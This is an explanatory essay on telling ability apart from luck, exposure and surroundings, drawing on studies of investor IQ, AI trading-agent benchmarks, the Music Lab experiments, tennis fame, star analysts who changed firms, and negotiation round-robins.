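An intelligence test taken before a person starts trading avoids part of this problem, because later success can't have raised the score. In *IQ, Trading Behavior, and Performance* (2012), Mark Grinblatt, Matti Keloharju and Juhani Linnainmaa matched two decades of Finnish conscripts' test scores with records of the men's later share trades.

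Men with higher scores chose better shares, timed the market better and traded at better prices. They were also less prone to the disposition effect, the habit of selling shares that have risen and keeping those that have fallen. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for other characteristics.

General ability therefore seems to help with investing, at least among private investors. The study could detect this because it compared large groups rather than individuals. A rich investor is not necessarily cleverer than a poor one, because luck can easily outweigh the advantage of a higher score in a single portfolio.

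Selection complicates the result, because an earlier study by the same researchers found that men with higher scores were more likely to own shares, even among the affluent. The low scorers who did trade may have been unusually interested in investing or unusually confident. The result is also weak evidence about professional managers, whose scores probably cover a much narrower range.

### AI agents in live markets

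An AI trading agent is a language model that reads prices and news and decides what to buy and sell. Evaluators can give every model the same money, news and harness. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models this way over 50 trading days from August to October 2025, using simulated money and live prices. Each model divided one portfolio between cash and 15 large US shares. It divided another among yes-or-no bets on Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on future events.

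Every model made money in shares, with returns between 1.8% and 6.3%. On Polymarket, the results ranged from a gain of 21% to a loss of 58%. GPT-4.1 came first in shares but lost 34% on Polymarket. The models' Sharpe ratios (return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility) in the two markets had almost no correlation.

General capability didn't predict returns either. Yu and colleagues measured it with scores from LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The scores correlated with returns at 0.054 in shares and −0.38 on Polymarket. They conclude that high general ability does not imply strong financial performance.

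The evidence for that conclusion is weak. With only 21 models, a correlation of 0.054 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.5, and even −0.38 is compatible with zero. Noise in the returns also makes real correlations look weaker. If trading skill explained 5% of the variation in 50-day returns, a true correlation of 0.6 between general ability and trading skill would appear as only about 0.13. The same problems could explain the lack of correlation between the two markets. The models may have no trading skill that carries over between markets, or the contest may have been too short to show it.

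Yu and colleagues tried to rule out random guessing by having each portfolio follow its model's decisions after a delay. If the decisions were random, a delay of a few days should make no difference. On Polymarket, delays reduced returns by about 2 percentage points. In shares, a two-day delay improved returns by 0.03 points, so there was no sign that timely decisions helped.

In October 2025, Qian, Peng and colleagues had published a more optimistic report, *When Agents Trade*. They tested four kinds of agent, each with five different models, for two months trading Bitcoin, Ether, and shares in Tesla and the drug company BioMarin. They concluded that AI agents can trade profitably in real time and often do better than buying and holding.

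Their own results give limited support to the second claim. Tesla's shares rose by 47% in those two months, while the best agent made 41% on them. Some agents beat buying and holding on BioMarin, Bitcoin or Ether. But someone who divided their money equally among the four assets and held them would have made 14.8%, while the best combination of agent and model made about 10.7% by the same calculation.

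Qian and colleagues also found that the design of the agent mattered more than the choice of model. One agent, modelled on a hedge fund, lost 29.15% on Tesla and gained 39.66% on Ether with all five models. Identical results to two decimal places suggest that the agent's design, not the model, determined its trades. Another agent lost 39% on Tesla with GPT-4.1 and gained 22% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers ran each combination only once, so it is unclear how much of that gap would appear again.

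### Ninety-one runs of six models

Wang (2026) answered that question in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* by running the same models more than once in backtests, which replay past markets. Across 91 runs, six models traded shares in 56 large US companies in the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020.

Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in their random seed, had returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The seed sets arbitrary details, such as which code name each company gets when the real names are hidden, and language models also choose their words partly at random. In 2026 the average returns of the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart.

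None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. In the median run, exposure to the market and to investment styles such as growth stocks accounted for 78% of the return. The results of two of the models show how exposure can pass for skill:

| Period | Fund tracking the S&P 500 | Gemini 3.5 Flash: return (beta) | Claude Haiku 5.5: return (beta) |
|---|---|---|---|
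| 2026 rise | +12.1% | +6.3% (0.70) | +2.4% (0.23) |
| 2022 fall | −18.6% | −8.4% (0.46) | +1.4% (0.01) |
| 2020 crash and recovery | +17.2% | +13.7% (0.47) | +7.4% (0.23) |

Gemini looks like the better investor in 2026 and 2020, and Haiku looks much better in 2022. But Haiku had almost no exposure to the market in 2022, so it avoided the losses without having to pick good shares. A contest held in only one of these periods would mostly have rewarded whichever model happened to hold the right amount of stock.

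Wang also examined 9,101 individual trades, which provide far more observations than 91 final returns. He replaced the share in each trade with a random one from the same industry on the same day. The agents ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, while a model with no skill would on average rank at the 50th. The agents earned about as much when he removed the news headlines from their instructions.

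Backtests can also mislead, because information from the future can leak into them. A simple rule for trading on company news appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but many of those headlines had come out after the market closed. When he delayed each trade until it could actually have been made, the rule lost 0.07%.

A model may also have memorized the period from its training data. GPT-5.6 Luna's estimates of how particular shares moved in 2022 had a 0.69 correlation with the actual moves, even though it was given no market data. Wang therefore ran each period both with real company names and with code names. Returns averaged 1.3 points higher with the real names, but mainly because the agents held more of the market.

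The study is good evidence that these six agents had no large advantage in picking big American shares, but weaker evidence about AI trading in general, because the models were small or mid-sized, had no tools or long-term memory, and decided only once every five trading days. Each run's alpha also had a standard error of about 7.2% a year, which is too large for a single run to reveal a useful alpha of 3%. The average over all the runs is more informative, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.7% to 0.1%.

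### What a short contest can rank

The standard error of alpha is 7.2% after about a year, so it would be roughly 16% after a 50-day contest. A model would need a true alpha of more than 30% a year before we could expect its result to stand out from luck. No fund manager in the studies above needed an alpha that high to count as skilled.

The gap between seeds supports the same conclusion. If it grows with the square root of time, the 5.2-point gap in Wang's runs would shrink to about 2.4 points over 50 days. Among 21 equally good models, luck of that size would typically put the first and last about 8 points apart. In Yu and colleagues' share-trading contest, the first and last models were 4.5 points apart. The two benchmarks used different shares and rules, so the comparison is rough, but even half as much luck would explain nearly the whole spread.

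Organisers could run many copies of each model at the same time. By Wang's figures, about 19 runs of each would be enough to detect a true difference of 3 points over a year between two models in one market. This would show which model did better in that market, but not which would do better in the next one. A live contest can't repeat its 50 days under different conditions, and a backtest covering many years has to use periods that may be in the models' training data. The most believable ranking would combine many runs in several very different markets, subtract the effect of exposure and then check the result on new data.

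Short contests are better at measuring how much risk a model takes than how much skill it has. Fifty days of ordinary returns are enough to estimate volatility to within about 10%, but far too few to estimate alpha precisely. On Polymarket, one Qwen model had an annual volatility of 30% and another had 167%, a difference far too large to be explained by the length of the contest. But instructions can easily change how much risk a model takes. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the average share of its money in stocks fell by 30 percentage points. Even a ranking by caution therefore depends on both the models and their instructions.

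## Hit songs in parallel markets

Nobody can rerun the 50 days of a trading contest, or release a singer's first single again to see whether it would still become a hit. Fame raises a further problem because people often pay attention to what others are already paying attention to. Early success, deserved or not, therefore makes later success more likely, which sociologists call cumulative advantage. Where this effect is strong, a celebrity may owe a large audience more to a few early breaks than to talent.

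### Eight copies of one market

In 2004 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts of Columbia University built Music Lab, a website that let them run several copies of a music market at once. For the two experiments in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), they recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for American teenagers. Music Lab offered 48 songs by little-known bands. A student radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of them. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

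In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group and the rest to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Visitors to a world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, but nothing about the other worlds. Every count started at zero. The worlds had the same songs and the same kind of visitor, so any difference between them beyond sampling noise came from visitors influencing one another.

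The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in random order. The second listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. Visitors had about a 20% chance of listening to the current favourite in the first experiment and almost 50% in the second.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference in market share between two songs, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 if all songs get equally many downloads and close to 1 if one song gets every download. With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%, so a Gini coefficient of 0.5 means two songs differ by 2.1 percentage points on average, which equals the average share.

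A song's unpredictability is the average gap between its market shares in different worlds. A song with 6%, 2% and 1% of the downloads in three worlds has gaps of 4, 5 and 1 points, so its unpredictability is 3.3 points. The unpredictability of a whole market is the average over all its songs. Some gap would appear by chance even without social influence, so the researchers also randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and compared the halves.

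Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the Gini coefficients for both experiments:

| Experiment | Independent group | Eight worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 1: counts shown, random order | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| 2: counts shown, sorted by popularity | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Success was also less predictable in the worlds than in the independent group. Unpredictability rose by about 50% from the first experiment to the second, but the increase fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

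Quality still affected success, if we measure a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The market shares of the best songs varied most, so it was easier to predict which songs would fail than which good song would become the hit. A hit is therefore decent evidence that a song isn't terrible, but much weaker evidence that it is better than the song in tenth place.

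A real market runs only once, but repeating it would help to find the better songs. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds, the averages in the two experiments correlated at 0.93.

### False rankings

If popularity creates more popularity, false popularity might become real. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested this in a further experiment with 12,207 participants. After some worlds had run for a while, the researchers inverted the rankings by swapping the download counts of the most and least popular songs, the second and second-last, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

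Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the data and was more optimistic about merit. In all 20 pairs where the swap had promoted the song that independent listeners liked less, that song's lead shrank. Among the later visitors, the best song had already overtaken the worst, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other. The first result is effectively a tie, but the best song had started at the bottom of a page that people had to scroll through.

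An inferior option keeps its lead only if newcomers choose it at least as often as their predecessors did. In van de Rijt's example, 15% of people would choose option A if left alone, but by chance 95% of the first group choose it. If the next group compromises between its own taste and the first group's choices, 55% choose A. If the two groups are equally large, A's overall share falls to 75%, so an even smaller share of the following group chooses it.

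The correction can be slow, however. If each later group is as large as the first and compromises in the same way, A loses its overall majority after six more groups, but its share takes more than 300 groups to fall within five points of its natural 15%.

Van de Rijt also compared the early and late downloads in the original experiments. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the ranking of songs moved closer to the independent group's ranking. The average correlation between the two rose from 0.63 to 0.78 in the first experiment and from 0.57 to 0.66 in the second. Because small samples never reproduce a ranking exactly, even independent listeners in samples of the same size would have reached only about 0.79 and 0.75 by the later stage. Listeners therefore corrected much of the distortion in the order of the songs. But rank correlations ignore how far ahead the leaders are, so these results don't undermine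 the finding that download counts make success more unequal.

His argument also assumes that people can easily find the less popular options, and he explicitly leaves out media attention and limited shelf space. Every Music Lab visitor could click on all 48 songs, whereas radio listeners can't choose a song that no station plays. This difference matters because the download counts affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012, *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*). The median visitor listened to only one song, so songs had few chances to be heard.

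### A different audience

Most of the original participants were young Americans, who may be unusually easy to influence. For their 2009 replication, Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 people who were older and more international, and divided them among an independent group and two worlds. Inequality in the worlds was about the same as in the second experiment. Success in the worlds was again less predictable than in the independent group, but apparently more predictable than among the teenagers. The new participants listened to twice as many songs, which may have stopped good songs from going unnoticed.

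Different songs won with the new audience. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the teenagers' eight worlds, but it came fifth and sixth in the new audience's two worlds. Even when listeners couldn't see download counts, the two audiences' preferences correlated at only 0.37. The independent group's choices therefore measure how well a song suits one audience, not its wider merit. By 2009 Salganik and Watts were calling this "appeal" instead of quality.

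They also tested how well success with one audience predicts success with another. Compared with guessing that every song would get an equal market share, using the choices of independent listeners from the same audience reduced the error by 16% in the second experiment and 38% in the replication. Using the results of a world from the other audience barely helped, even though the songs were the same. It reduced the error by 2% in one direction and increased it by 3% in the other. Salganik and Watts call these figures purely suggestive, and predicting 48 exact market shares is a demanding test. The songs' average ranks with the two audiences still correlated at 0.52.

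Unlike a song, a musician can change. She can use the money from a first hit to practise full-time, or give up after a flop. She can also release many songs, which gives an audience more chances to correct its first impression. Researchers have to assign early success at random to find out how it affects people.

### Early success at random

In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) tested whether early success breeds more success on four real websites: the funding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org (listed in Healy 2014, *success breeds success up to a point*). On Kickstarter, they picked projects that had no donations and gave them zero, one or four. Van de Rijt later reported that projects given four donations went on to attract 8.16 times as many as projects given none, but only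 1.91 times as many as projects given one. The second difference could have been due to chance.

Despite the large ratio, the gifts made no detectable difference to how many projects reached their funding goal. On Epinions, reviews given four positive ratings by the researchers later got 19% more positive ratings from other people than reviews given none, but 9% fewer than reviews given one. In *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), Soong Moon Kang, one of the researchers, concluded that the initial boost is what matters and that it helps most when people start with very little.

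The effect on petitions was weaker still. The first experiment, with 200 petitions, found that giving them signatures had no significant effect. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated it with 400 and found that more signatures at the start led to slightly more later.

The Wikipedia results are the most interesting for judging people because they show that luck can improve performance. *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* describes an experiment that gave "barnstars", awards that editors give one another, to randomly chosen members of the most productive 1% of editors. Twelve of the recipients later got further awards from other editors, compared with two people in the control group. The recipients also did more work, with median productivity 60% higher than the control group's over the next 90 days. Someone who saw only the later records would correctly conclude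 that the recipients had contributed more, but might never guess that they had been chosen at random.

Undeserved criticism may have less effect than undeserved praise. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly up-voted or down-voted some comments in a set of more than 100,000 online comments. Both kinds of vote attracted more of the same, but according to the review, other users added enough up-votes to cancel out the down-votes.

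All these experiments show what an undeserved advantage can do, but not how often real careers begin with one. National Geographic's report on the 2014 study pointed out that early advantages outside an experiment may go to people who deserve them, so that small differences in quality gradually grow. Testing this requires a measure of performance that doesn't depend on the audience.

### Fame and performance in tennis

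Tennis has such a measure in its official ranking, which adds up the points a player has won in tournaments over the past year. Fans don't vote on it. *Untangling Performance from Success* (Yucesoy and Barabási, 2015) compared the results of ranked male professionals from 2008 to 2015 with the number of visits to their Wikipedia pages.

At first sight the link looks loose. Players ranked around 1,000th received anywhere from 10 to 100,000 visits a year, and rank alone explained 29% of the variation in page views. Yucesoy and Barabási then included the prestige of the tournament, the number of matches played in it, the rank of the best opponent and the length of the player's career. Adding these factors together explained only 31%, but multiplying them explained 60%. Their final model is

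$$\text{views} = \frac{\text{years}}{\text{rank}} \times \left(A \times \text{points} \times \text{matches} \times e^{\text{gap}} + C\right)$$

where *points* is the number of ranking points that the tournament offers its winner. The *gap* is the difference in rank between the player and his best opponent, divided by the player's own rank, and it is zero if he meets nobody ranked above him. A and C are the same for every player. Yucesoy and Barabási estimated them as 3.747 and 7,929 from the first two years of data, and the model then predicted most page views over the next five years well.

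Suppose the top-ranked player wins a Grand Slam tournament, which takes seven matches and earns 2,000 points. The term in brackets is then 3.747 × 2,000 × 7 + 7,929, or about 60,400. It is 7,929 when he isn't playing, so winning multiplies his page views by about 7.6. When neither is playing, a player ranked 100th with an equally long career would get a hundredth of the top-ranked player's views.

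The exceptions also support the link with performance. Most of the players who were much more popular than the model predicted had done very well in junior or doubles tournaments, which the model doesn't include. Novak Djokovic's brother was the only one whose fame Yucesoy and Barabási couldn't explain by his results.

This is good evidence that fame in men's tennis mostly follows performance, but 60% may overstate the role of skill. Prestigious tournaments bring attention to everyone who plays in them, win or lose, and the model counts some of that attention as an effect of performance. The fit also depends heavily on the stars, because they get far more page views than everyone else, and the predictions were less accurate for lower-ranked players.

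Fame can also exaggerate differences in performance. Early in a career, average page views rise roughly with the inverse square of rank, so a player who climbs from 200th to 100th gets about four times as many. Endorsement income can track performance even less closely. In 2014 Djokovic ranked above Roger Federer and won over $12.1 million in prize money to Federer's $4.2 million, but he made $21 million from endorsements to Federer's roughly $52 million. Anna Kournikova was the second-best-paid woman in tennis in 2003, although she had never ranked higher than eighth.

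### When fame is evidence of ability

Fame says most about skill when performers have to keep producing results that the audience doesn't determine. A tennis player's results don't depend on what the crowd thinks of him, and he has to play again next week. In a music market, the audience's choices determine who succeeds, and one lucky start can affect all the later choices. So a famous tennis player is probably very good at tennis, while a singer with one hit may be hardly better than many unknown singers.

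Even in tennis, fame is direct evidence only of tennis ability. If a model explains 60% of the variation in page views, its predictions correlate with page views at about 0.77. Suppose tennis performance correlates with general ability at 0.24, as chess skill does with cognitive ability. If general ability affects fame only through tennis performance, fame and general ability correlate at 0.77 × 0.24, or about 0.19. The more famous of two randomly chosen players would then have the greater general ability about 56% of the time. The 0.24 comes from chess and could easily be wrong for tennis, but even a correlation of 0.5 would raise the 56% only to about 63%.

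Success in a second domain would be better evidence if the performer's existing audience didn't produce it. For example, a tennis champion's best-selling novel would be much more informative if the champion had published it under a pseudonym and nobody had found out.

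## Star analysts who changed employers

A tennis champion can write under a pseudonym so that her fame doesn't affect how readers judge her writing. An employee can't use a pseudonym to remove her employer's influence on her work, but she can do the same job for a different employer.

Following analysts who change firms is much more informative than comparing the staff of two firms, because only the surroundings change. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, report that one in five analysts at the investment firm Sanford C. Bernstein became a star, compared with one in 30 at Merrill Lynch. They credit Bernstein with developing its people. But Bernstein also screened 100 résumés and interviewed 40 to 50 candidates for each post, so it may simply have hired better analysts.

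### Wall Street's ranked analysts

A stock analyst at an investment bank studies the companies in one industry and advises large investors on which shares to buy. Every year the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks money managers which analysts have helped them most. They score analysts on six criteria, including earnings estimates, stock selection, written reports and how easy the analyst is to reach. The magazine gives larger investors more weight and lists the top four analysts in each industry. Groysberg and his co-authors counted anyone on the lists from 1988 to 1996 as a star, which gave them 1,052 stars at 78 banks. In 1996 fewer than 5% of analysts made the list.

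Analysts are good subjects because little else changes when they switch banks. They usually keep the same industry, clients and city. The researchers interviewed people on Wall Street, and 85% of them thought an analyst's performance didn't depend on the employer.

The results suggest otherwise. In the year after a move, 46% of the stars did poorly. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that the decline depended on where the analysts went. The 2004 article gives the share of each kind of move:

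| Move | Share of moves | Performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| From one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one | about 25% | Fell the most |
| Between banks with similar resources | 57% | Fell for two years, then matched analysts who had stayed |
| From a smaller bank to one of the six biggest | 18% | No significant fall, but no improvement |

Stars who brought colleagues with them also had no significant decline. The pattern in the table is more informative than the 20% figure, because the 2004 article doesn't explain how it converts a four-place ranking into a percentage. One of its examples is James Cunningham, the top-ranked specialty chemicals analyst, who dropped to third when he left F. Eberstadt for First Boston.

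The interviews suggest why a smaller bank could be a handicap. One star who had left Merrill Lynch spent three days trying to get information from a company, which an assistant at Merrill would have done in under an hour. *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues* also reports that stars who joined a bank to start new activities had a lasting decline in performance, while those who reinforced existing activities had only a short one. Stars who start something new have fewer people and systems to rely on.

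### Would the stars have slipped anyway?

Some analysts become stars partly by luck, and their results should get worse even if they never change jobs. Suppose lasting ability and luck each account for half of the variation in analysts' yearly scores. Analysts who score 2 points above average this year will then average 1 point above it next year. The 20% figure compares movers with their own earlier results, so it probably includes some of this decline.

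Stars who stayed also reached the list partly by luck, so comparing movers with them helps separate the effect of moving from that of fading luck. If the stayers drop by 1 point and the movers by 1.4, the move seems to account for the extra 0.4. Analysts who moved between similar banks matched the stayers only from the third year on. Fading luck alone would not produce a gap that opens when people move and closes two years later.

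The comparison can still mislead if the movers had been luckier than the stayers before they moved. Suppose banks poach analysts straight after their best years, and the movers had been 2.8 points above average. They would then drop by 1.4 points even if moving did no harm. When a bank announced that it had hired a star, its share price fell by 0.74% on average, and Groysberg and colleagues suggest that this is because shareholders expect stars to leave near their peak. Movers are also an unusual group, since Groysberg and Nanda found in a related study that stars were less likely than other analysts to move to another firm. The fairest comparison would match each mover with a stayer who had held the same ranks for several years.

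Luck is a weaker explanation for why the destination mattered. An analyst who has just had a lucky year should slip back whether she joins a bigger bank or a smaller one. Luck could still explain the difference if the biggest banks hired only people with long, reliable records, and analysts left those banks when they expected a bad year. That may account for some of the pattern, but it would also have to explain why bringing colleagues along made a difference, so the employer more likely affected the results.

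An employer may affect an analyst's ranking without affecting the quality of their work, because the rankings are votes and a big bank's sales force can make its analysts better known. Gresse and Porteu de la Morandiere (2016), in *Rising and Senior Stars in European Financial Analyst Rankings*, studied 15 years of European data and found that popularity mattered more than skill, and that the size of the employer mattered most. Analysts needed good recommendations to get onto the list, but not to stay on it. If the American rankings work the same way, a star who moves to a small bank may give advice that is just as good but goes unnoticed. Groysberg and his co-authors defend the rankings by citing evidence that ranked analysts forecast more accurately than unranked ones. That evidence supports using the list to identify good analysts, but it doesn't show that those who fell in the rankings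 after moving had started to forecast worse.

Women were an exception, and Groysberg (2011) writes in *Transferable skills?* that female stars often continued to do well after a move. He gives two reasons: they had relied less on male-dominated networks inside the firm, so they lost less by leaving, and they chose their new employers more carefully. The first reason means that their skills were more portable, but choosing carefully would have helped them avoid bad moves even if their skills were no more portable than men's. Comparing the results of men and women alone can't show how much each reason contributed.

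### Receivers, punters and surgeons

American football avoids the problem with votes because it has game statistics. Groysberg, Robin Abrahams and Lex Sant compared star players who switched teams with those who stayed. According to MIT ILP's *Star Power*, they wanted to study quarterbacks, but the best ones rarely change teams, so they chose wide receivers, who catch passes, and punters, who kick the ball downfield.

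Roberto (2014) recounts in *Chasing Stars* that NFL receivers got worse after switching teams, by more than normal ageing would explain, but punters did not. A receiver has to know the team's system of plays and his quarterback's habits, whereas a punter depends much less on his teammates. In *NFL Study Sheds Light on Teams* (The Harvard Crimson, 2008), Abrahams compares punters to retail brokers, who also work fairly independently.

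This is useful evidence against the idea that stars simply fall back to average, because star punters should fall back too. The evidence would be stronger if luck affected both positions equally. If punters' statistics vary less from year to year, star punters owe less to luck and should fall back less.

Many heart surgeons operate at more than one hospital during the same period, which allows an even closer comparison because a surgeon's age and training are the same at each. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) measured performance by patient deaths and found that a surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done there. Operations at other hospitals made no significant difference.

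Suppose a surgeon has recently done 100 operations at one hospital and 10 at another. The finding suggests that much of the benefit of this practice stays at the hospital where he did the operations, so he doesn't bring the full benefit of all 110 to either one. This may be because he learns how to work with a particular hospital's staff and equipment. The result depends on adjusting properly for how ill the patients were, since a surgeon might take his most difficult cases to one hospital. The study also measures only the benefit of recent practice, not the rest of a surgeon's skill, including the medical training he needs at both hospitals.

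### Splitting a result between worker and firm

Economists have a general method for this kind of problem. John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis applied it to the pay of more than a million French workers in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms* (1999). In its simplest form, the model is

**y = worker effect + firm effect + error**

where *y* is the result, such as a wage or a performance score. The worker effect is what a person takes from job to job, the firm effect is what a firm adds to the result of anyone who works there, and the error is everything else, including luck.

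Suppose Maya works at a firm called North and scores 10, while Tom works at South and scores 6. Maya could be 4 points better than Tom, North could add 4 points more than South, or the gap could be a mix of the two. Watching them for another ten years in the same jobs would not show which is true. But if Maya moves to South and scores 7, then, ignoring luck, North adds 3 points more than South, and Maya is 1 point better than Tom.

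The model also predicts that Tom would score 9 at North. If he moves there and scores 9, that is some evidence that the two effects add. If he still scores 6, North may suit Maya in particular.

The model can estimate only the differences between workers and between firms, because adding 5 points to both workers and subtracting 5 from both firms would leave every prediction unchanged. If nobody moves between these firms and a third one, the model can't compare their staff with the third firm's, just as Elo ratings from separate pools of players can't be compared. Maya's 1-point advantage may be only domain skill, since she did the same job at both firms.

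The estimates have several known biases:

- **Lucky years before a move.** If 2 of Maya's 10 points at North were luck, North's true advantage is 1 point rather than 3. The model assumes that people don't choose when or where to move because of their luck.
- **Too few movers.** With hundreds of movers, errors from ordinary luck would mostly cancel out, but North's estimate depends on Maya alone. If it is 2 points too high, the model will rate everyone who stayed at North 2 points too low. Firms then seem to differ more than they do, and firms that look too good have workers who look too weak. This can hide a real tendency for able people to gather at good firms.
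- **The cost of moving.** If every move temporarily costs 1 point, people who move to a worse firm make the gap between firms look too large, and people who move to a better one make it look too small. Averaging moves in both directions removes this error.
- **Lasting benefits.** Lehman Brothers gave its analysts a 13-week training programme. If an analyst takes what she learned there to another bank, the model counts it as part of her.

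The model fits the star analysts reasonably well in the first two years. Analysts who move to a weaker bank lose support and also suffer a setback from the move itself. Those who move to a similar bank suffer only the setback, and for those who move to a stronger bank, better support may offset it. But the setback seems to disappear by the third year, so the analysts who moved to stronger banks should then have improved, and they didn't. One possible reason is that a ranking with four places leaves a star little room to rise.

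CBS News' *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* states that individual ability accounts for just 30% of a star's performance and the company for 70%. Those figures come from a study of 2,086 mutual fund managers that Groysberg and colleagues cite in their article, not from data on the analysts. Such a split can also mislead because it depends on which firms are in the sample. If every fund company gave its managers identical support, differences between companies would explain none of the variation in performance, even though each manager would need that support as much as before.

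An analyst's colleagues can also change while the firm stays the same. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What It Takes to Make 'Star' Hires Pay Off* reports that analysts did better when they had more high-quality colleagues, so one person's worker effect can be part of another's surroundings.

### Power that comes with an office

Political leaders are harder to separate from their surroundings than analysts are, because much of what they can do depends on the office they hold. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Somebody replied that, by that definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin.

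Patel thinks this shows that his definition confused intelligence with power. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate and follow its decisions, not because he reasons better than everyone else. Patel argues that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people because their designers meant them to reward strategic reasoning. Outside such games, power depends more on the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together. Brilliance without that authority may bring little power. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty.

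One reply is that a president first had to win the office against rivals, before he had its authority. One of Patel's readers asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and pointed out that intelligence can strongly influence power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, since charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power also matter. Another reader responded to *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* by arguing that power goes to whoever is best placed to direct other people's behaviour, and that this depends on complex social dynamics.

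The reply is right that winning an election takes some kind of ability, but it doesn't show that this ability is exceptional reasoning, and luck has little chance to average out over one or two wins. Patel's own evidence is also weak. He suggests that extreme power may be less closely related to abstract intelligence than to height, but he gives no data. Range restriction would also weaken any such correlation among heads of state.

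To divide a leader's achievements by the resources used, researchers would first need a value for the office. Very close elections could show how much the office contributes. Across many elections decided by a few hundred votes, the winners and losers are probably about equally able on average, so any large difference in what they can do a year later would come mainly from the office. Researchers could also look at what leaders can still get done after they step down. Their ability hasn't changed overnight, although they keep some of their contacts and reputation.

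Measuring what a person adds requires several people who have held the same office, preferably including some who have held more than one office. Mayors who become governors could serve the same purpose as Maya in the example above. Almost nobody has led two countries, so no similar chain of movers connects presidencies.

None of these comparisons would show whether leaders get into office by reasoning unusually well. Researchers would need test scores from before the candidates entered politics, for the losers as well as the winners. The Swedish military records come closest to this. They showed no relation between cognitive ability and differences in prestige among a group of occupations that included member of parliament, which gives Patel some support. But a member of parliament has far less power than a head of state, and Sweden has had too few prime ministers to repeat the comparison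 for them.

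## Negotiation, persuasion and deception games

Just as an analyst's results depend partly on her employer, a negotiator's depend partly on the other party, who is also trying to do well. A seller who gets a high price may be a skilled negotiator, may have met a buyer who gives in easily, or may have got on unusually well with that buyer. *It Takes Two*, an article about research on witness interviews, makes the same point about conversation in general. Each person brings out different qualities in the other, so it is hard to tell how much of the social skill belongs to each.

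### Dividing a result between two people

One meeting can't separate these explanations, but many meetings can if researchers decide who meets whom. In a round-robin design, everyone in a group deals with everyone else. The psychologist David Kenny's social relations model then divides each result into five parts:

**result = average + actor effect + partner effect + relationship effect + error**

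The actor effect is how much better or worse than average a person does across all partners. The partner effect is how much better or worse other people do when they deal with that person. The relationship effect is the part of a pair's result that the two people's separate effects don't predict. The error is the part that would change if the same two people met again.

The arithmetic is easiest when sellers and buyers form separate groups. Suppose three sellers each negotiate with the same three buyers and earn these profits:

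| Seller | With Raj | With Sofia | With Kurt | Seller's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | $70 | $56 | $54 | $60 |
| Omar | $52 | $54 | $44 | $50 |
| Lena | $46 | $40 | $34 | $40 |
| Average with this buyer | $56 | $50 | $44 | $50 |

Ida earns $10 more than the overall average of $50, so her actor effect is +10. Sellers earn $6 more than average from Raj, so his partner effect is +6. Together these predict that Ida will earn $66 from Raj. She actually earns $70, and the extra $4 is the relationship effect plus error. If Ida had met only Kurt, and Omar only Sofia, both sellers would have earned $54 and looked equally good.

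In this table, the model attributes 68% of the variation in profits to differences between sellers, 25% to differences between buyers, and the other 7% to the pairings and error.

### How consistent negotiators are

In 2008 Hillary Anger Elfenbein and four colleagues studied negotiations among nearly 150 MBA students. According to Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*, the students negotiated in round robins, each facing every other member of a group of four or five. Each pairing used a different simulation, such as a merger or a car purchase. The researchers scored how much value each student created and claimed, and found that consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46% of the variation in scores.

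That 46% is a large share for a social task. If all of it reflects lasting negotiating ability, the higher scorer in a single negotiation is the better negotiator about 74% of the time. Averaging over four partners raises this to about 84%. The consistency is more impressive because the simulations differed, although all were negotiations. The other 54% is harder to interpret because each pair met only once, so the study could not separate relationship effects from error.

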